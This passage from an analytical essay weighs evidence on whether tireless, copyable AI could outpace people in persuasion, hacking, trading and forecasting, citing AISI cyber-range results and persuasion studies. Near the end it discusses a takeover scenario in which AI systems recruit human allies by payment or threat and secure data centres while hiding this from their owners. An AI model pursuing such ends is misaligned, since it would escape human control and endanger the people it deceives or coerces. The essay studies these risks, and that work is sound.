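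These objections weaken the argument from numbers but don't refute it. If output grew with the square root of the number of workers, as in the illustration for AI research, 300 million copies would do as much as about 17,000 perfectly coordinated ones. That many wouldn't overwhelm humanity by numbers alone, but if they were skilled and shared an aim, they could still do a great deal of damage.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best people at tasks that bring significant power when done very well, such as research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The source of the advantage doesn't matter, so a system that wins arguments could meet this definition through speed or through a better understanding of people. A large group of copies of Karnofsky's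 human-level system might also meet it, although a single copy would not.

### Persuasion

AI already outperforms skilled people at persuasion in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about something non-political.

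| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and stood to win up to £1,000. Many later practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. This coaching narrowed the gap between them and the AI but didn't close it.

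The AI's advantage came largely from how fast it could write. Debaters took an average of 95 seconds to write a reply, which averaged 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The limit also reduced the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation, from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Counting only accurate claims accounted for less, so the number of claims seems to have mattered more than their accuracy. But the experiment changed length and speed together, and the number of claims may be correlated with other things that persuade people. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the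 AI relied on its faster output than that factual claims explain the whole effect.

Even the slowed-down AI matched elite debaters, which takes considerable ability. Typing fast helped only because the AI had relevant things to say. The result is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity, where the advantage comes from speed.

Patience made no measurable difference. The human persuaders showed no decline over successive conversations, and the slowed-down AI lost its lead even though its conversations had as many turns as before. But these conversations typically took only 14 minutes, and stamina might matter more in a campaign that lasts months.

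Insight into individual people also added little to persuasion in an earlier study. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people across 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point.

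The models also did worse when told to use some psychological techniques, such as appealing to the other person's moral values, than when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to provide facts and evidence worked best and added 2.3 points.

More capable models were only modestly more persuasive. Models trained with ten times as much computing power scored about 1.6 points higher. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently in the final stage. Increasing general ability is therefore not the only way to make an AI more persuasive, and may not be the cheapest.

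The two studies show that AI could overtake the best human persuaders in text without superhuman insight into people. They don't show what an intellect far beyond any person's could do. The 2025 study used models that are now old, and a questionnaire reveals much less about someone than years of private messages would. A system that understood people far better might also gain much more from the same information.

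The persuasive gain from making more claims probably has a limit too. In the 2025 study, each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points, so 25 more would predict a gain of 7.5. In the 2026 study, the full-speed AI made about 25 more claims than the slowed-down one but gained only 4.2 points. The studies differ in other ways, but a limit is plausible because people can read only so fast, and a 294-word reply already takes most people more than a minute to read.

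The AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a non-political chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years raised it by 6.6 pence.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also argued that tests in which people lose little by being persuaded reveal little about this. People who give away a few pence of an unexpected bonus lose little, so the prediction stands, though a broader claim that AI can't beat trained persuaders would be wrong.

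Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An AI could talk to the same people again, but nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

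Copying could matter more than any of this in a large campaign. Holding a 14-minute conversation with each of ten million voters would take about 2.3 million hours, which is a year's work for about 1,200 full-time canvassers. Copies of an AI could do it in a few days if enough voters were willing to talk. That condition is hard to meet. The researchers paid their participants about £12 an hour, and outside a study, getting people's attention may be harder than changing their minds.

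### Hacking

Attacks on computer networks provide better evidence about long tasks, because a tester can see how far each model gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished 16. Both could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts. It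 was also the first model to complete a second range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The token limit was the same, so the differences must come from the models. A model could complete twice as many attacks by becoming slightly more reliable, without being able to do harder steps. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need to get 96.3% of steps right to finish three times in ten, and 98.4% to finish six times in ten.

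Effort also matters. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes tests of models with different token limits. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon at 80% success from about 2 hours to 14.

Newer models gained more than older ones from the same increase in budget. In hacking, then, extra effort helps more when ability is higher, at least up to the budgets AISI tried. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether a step has worked, which makes further attempts useful. On a set of medical questions, where the models had little way to check their answers, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

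An AI can use a larger token limit for one long attempt, more careful reasoning at each step or several shorter attempts. An improvement under a larger limit therefore doesn't show whether persistence, concentration or something like copying produced it.

AISI's hardest range so far gives clearer evidence of ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never succeeded. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

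GPT-5.6 Sol is as tireless as its successors, so tirelessness can't explain the difference between them. AISI saw the newer models form hypotheses, test them with experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. AISI described this as "original and experimental security research" in a statement quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

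Continuous work still helped the newer models finish sooner. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, or more than five eight-hour working days. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours. Its runs also cost less, $168 rather than $429, so here a better model made the work succeed and also reduced how much was needed.

The security company Irregular found a similar difference between models in an evaluation it carried out with OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

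None of this shows that the models could break into any well-run organisation, and the test may overstate their chances on a defended network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, one of Windows' main protections. No human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. According to Help Net Security, AISI expects better tools, larger budgets or human guidance to improve the results, so the test may also understate what the models can do on a network like this one.

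Both ranges tested one agent at a time, but in July 2026 about 700 agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part together in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Large numbers of agents could help attackers most when there are many separate targets. If one copy of a model can't find a way into a single well-protected target, other copies are likely to fail for the same reason.

### Making money

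A rule that professional investors use shows how much skill and quantity each contribute to trading. The economist Richard Grinold published it in 1989:

information ratio ≈ skill × √(number of independent bets a year).

An investor's information ratio is how much they beat the market by, relative to the extra risk they take. Their skill is the correlation between their forecasts and what happens. With a skill of 0.05 and 100 bets a year, the ratio is 0.5. Doubling the skill to 0.1 raises the ratio to 1. If skill stays at 0.05 but the investor works 4.6 times as many hours, and so makes 460 equally good bets, the ratio rises to 1.07.

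By this measure, working without stopping helps slightly more than doubling skill. But the extra bets have to be independent, which is difficult to achieve. A thousand copies of one model watching the same shares would probably all make the same bet. They would do better if each studied a different market, although a shared misjudgement could still affect all of them. For decades, banks and funds have also used software that trades without rest, so a tireless AI would be competing with other systems that don't stop.

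A trader without an edge can lose money even if it can trade around the clock, as an early contest with real money illustrated. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 held in late 2025, six leading models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies. All six could trade at any hour, but four lost money. The contest is weak evidence about the models' skill because it lasted only a couple of weeks and allowed bets with borrowed money, so luck played a large part. The models are also now more than a year old.

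Running a business also requires other abilities, such as refusing bad deals. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude lost money. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes below cost. Anthropic later reported that newer models with better tools mostly avoided losses, but staff could still talk them into bad deals. These mistakes differ from the lost deliveries in *Vending-Bench* because Claude knew who its customers were and what they wanted, but was too eager to please them.

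A better memory would help a model running a shop with forgotten orders, and more working hours would help it serve customers at night. Neither would teach it when to refuse, but training might, without making it more intelligent in general, since many ordinary shopkeepers know not to sell below cost.

Karnofsky expects AI systems to earn money quickly because each could have the skills of a highly paid scientist, programmer or trader. But that high pay depends on the skills being scarce. The world has only tens of millions of professional programmers, so 300 million more could not all earn what programmers earn today. Their total output might still be enormous, but much of the benefit would go to customers through lower prices.

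A firm with the only such system could do much better for a while. If it earned 5% a month on $1 billion, it would have about $1.4 billion after a seven-month lead. Once rivals had equally good systems, they would find the same underpriced shares and unmet demand, and most of the extra profit would disappear. Patel's automated firm would face this problem as soon as a competitor could copy an equally good workforce. The fastest firm would then take each opportunity first, even if its ideas were no better than its rivals'.

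How long such a lead lasts therefore matters. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that on The Last Ones, a hacking test, models that anyone can download trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months. Trading may be different, since a firm can keep its data and methods secret even when everyone has the same model. A lead would be worth far more if the firm used it to buy things that rivals can't copy, such as land, factories or most of the available chips.

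### Forecasting and long-range strategy

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022) that better thinking helps less the further ahead someone plans. They note that the real world is much less predictable than a board game, so a planner soon reaches the limit of what anyone could foresee. They conclude that an AI with long-term goals would have little strategic advantage over people who use AI tools for short-term tasks.

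Evidence about business leaders gives their view some support. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) compared Swedish chief executives with other men who had taken the same military tests at about 18. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, which is high but far from exceptional. This suggests that the job rewards many things besides intelligence, but it doesn't show how much a far more intelligent strategist would gain, because companies also choose leaders for their social skills, experience and connections.

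A simple case shows the argument's strength and its weakness. Suppose a plan works only if the planner correctly predicts every event in a series. One planner is right about each event 80% of the time, and another 90%.

| Events to predict | Weaker planner succeeds | Stronger planner succeeds |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% |

With 20 events, both planners will probably fail, so being stronger helps little with any single plan. But the stronger planner is about ten times as likely to succeed, which would matter to someone who could try many plans and lose little when one failed. If the later events are pure chance, they don't increase that ratio.

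Strategists also revise their plans as events unfold, which turns one long plan into a series of shorter ones, each based on better information. Barak and Edelman expect people with AI tools to revise plans about as well as an AI acting alone. That seems reasonable when decisions are weeks apart, but when they come every few seconds, a person who must approve each one will slow the system down or approve moves without understanding them.

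The cyber ranges show that current models can carry out long sequences of actions in a setting that responds immediately. This is weak evidence about diplomacy or war, where the effect of a move may not be visible for years. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents abandoned reasonable ideas after weak tests and had trouble even with six days of research. Evidence about ten-year plans will probably arrive too slowly to settle the argument soon.

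Forecasting is easier to test. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially teams of people using simple automated tools. They think people already forecast nearly as well as the randomness of events allows.

The usual way of scoring forecasts shows what such a limit means. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

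*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

When the true chance of an event is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.21 on average, only slightly better than the 0.22 of one who says 60%. But that difference could be worth a lot of money. Someone who can pay 60 cents for a ticket with a 70% chance of paying $1 makes an average profit of about 17%, and a tireless system could look for such bets all day. A small gain in accuracy may bring a large advantage if the forecaster can use it often and nobody else has it.

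In 2026, an AI system won a Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest in which people and AI systems estimate the probabilities of events over several months. This counts against the view that AI can't match good human forecasters. It doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform teams of trained people. Coming first among many individuals may require only a slightly better score, and a crowd's combined forecast often beats those of nearly all its members.

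Diligence may also have contributed to the victory. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the time a question is open, so forecasters score better if they answer every question early and revise their answers whenever news arrives. Most people can't do that for months alongside a job. A test of judgement alone would have people and AI systems forecast the same events at the same moment, from the same information, with limited time to think.

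The 2026 results count less against Barak and Edelman's argument than against a general claim that AI can't beat people at forecasting, because Metaculus Cup questions resolve within months and their argument concerns plans over much longer periods. The persuasion experiments don't test their main comparison either, because Hackenburg and colleagues blocked copying and pasting to keep the human persuaders from using AI-written text. A debater with an AI assistant might have matched the AI, or might just have passed on its messages.

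### What tireless work cannot buy

An AI that never stops working can fill in a thousand applications for a banking licence overnight, but an official still has to grant one. Legal authority depends on recognition by courts, governments and other institutions, and an AI can't force them to give it by working more.

Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could get around this by recruiting human allies. These people could own property, rent servers and sign contracts on the systems' behalf, in return for money or promises, or under threat. Many copies could search for willing people efficiently. But the persuasion experiments provide little evidence that an AI could keep such allies. Moving an opinion by 13 points, with about 2 left some months later, is much easier than getting someone to take serious legal risks for years. Money may work better than argument, as it does for human criminals,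 though each new ally is another person who could go to the police.

Building trust can take time that neither faster thinking nor more copies of an AI can shorten. A supplier, for example, earns a reputation by delivering on time for five years. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the persuaders and participants were strangers, so the AI's lead might not hold against a friend or a family doctor. An AI could work through people or companies that are already trusted, but it would then depend on them, and also on the company that supplies the model, which can decide what the model will argue for.

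AI systems are also limited by people's physical control of the machines they run on. Karnofsky accepts that people could switch off the servers, so his scenario requires the AI systems to secure their own premises before anyone realises what they are doing. Hiding this from a data centre's owners would take skill as well as numbers. The limit would weaken if companies and armies put AI in charge of many robots, vehicles and weapons, which he considers likely.

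Defenders may have the same tools as attackers. In August 2026, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). AISI used several leading models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, and all of them found something worth fixing. But one basic commercial alarm system failed to flag any of the agents' activity.

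Attackers will get similar tools. In 2025, AISI found that freely downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in hacking, and it has since measured smaller gaps. Defenders who get access to a new model first therefore have some months to use it, though attackers who steal or misuse a leading model won't have to wait.

Suppose a network has ten weaknesses, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker has a 30% chance of finding each. The attacker then has a 97% chance of getting in. If the defenders run an equally good model and fix nine of the weaknesses before the attack begins, the chance falls to 30%.
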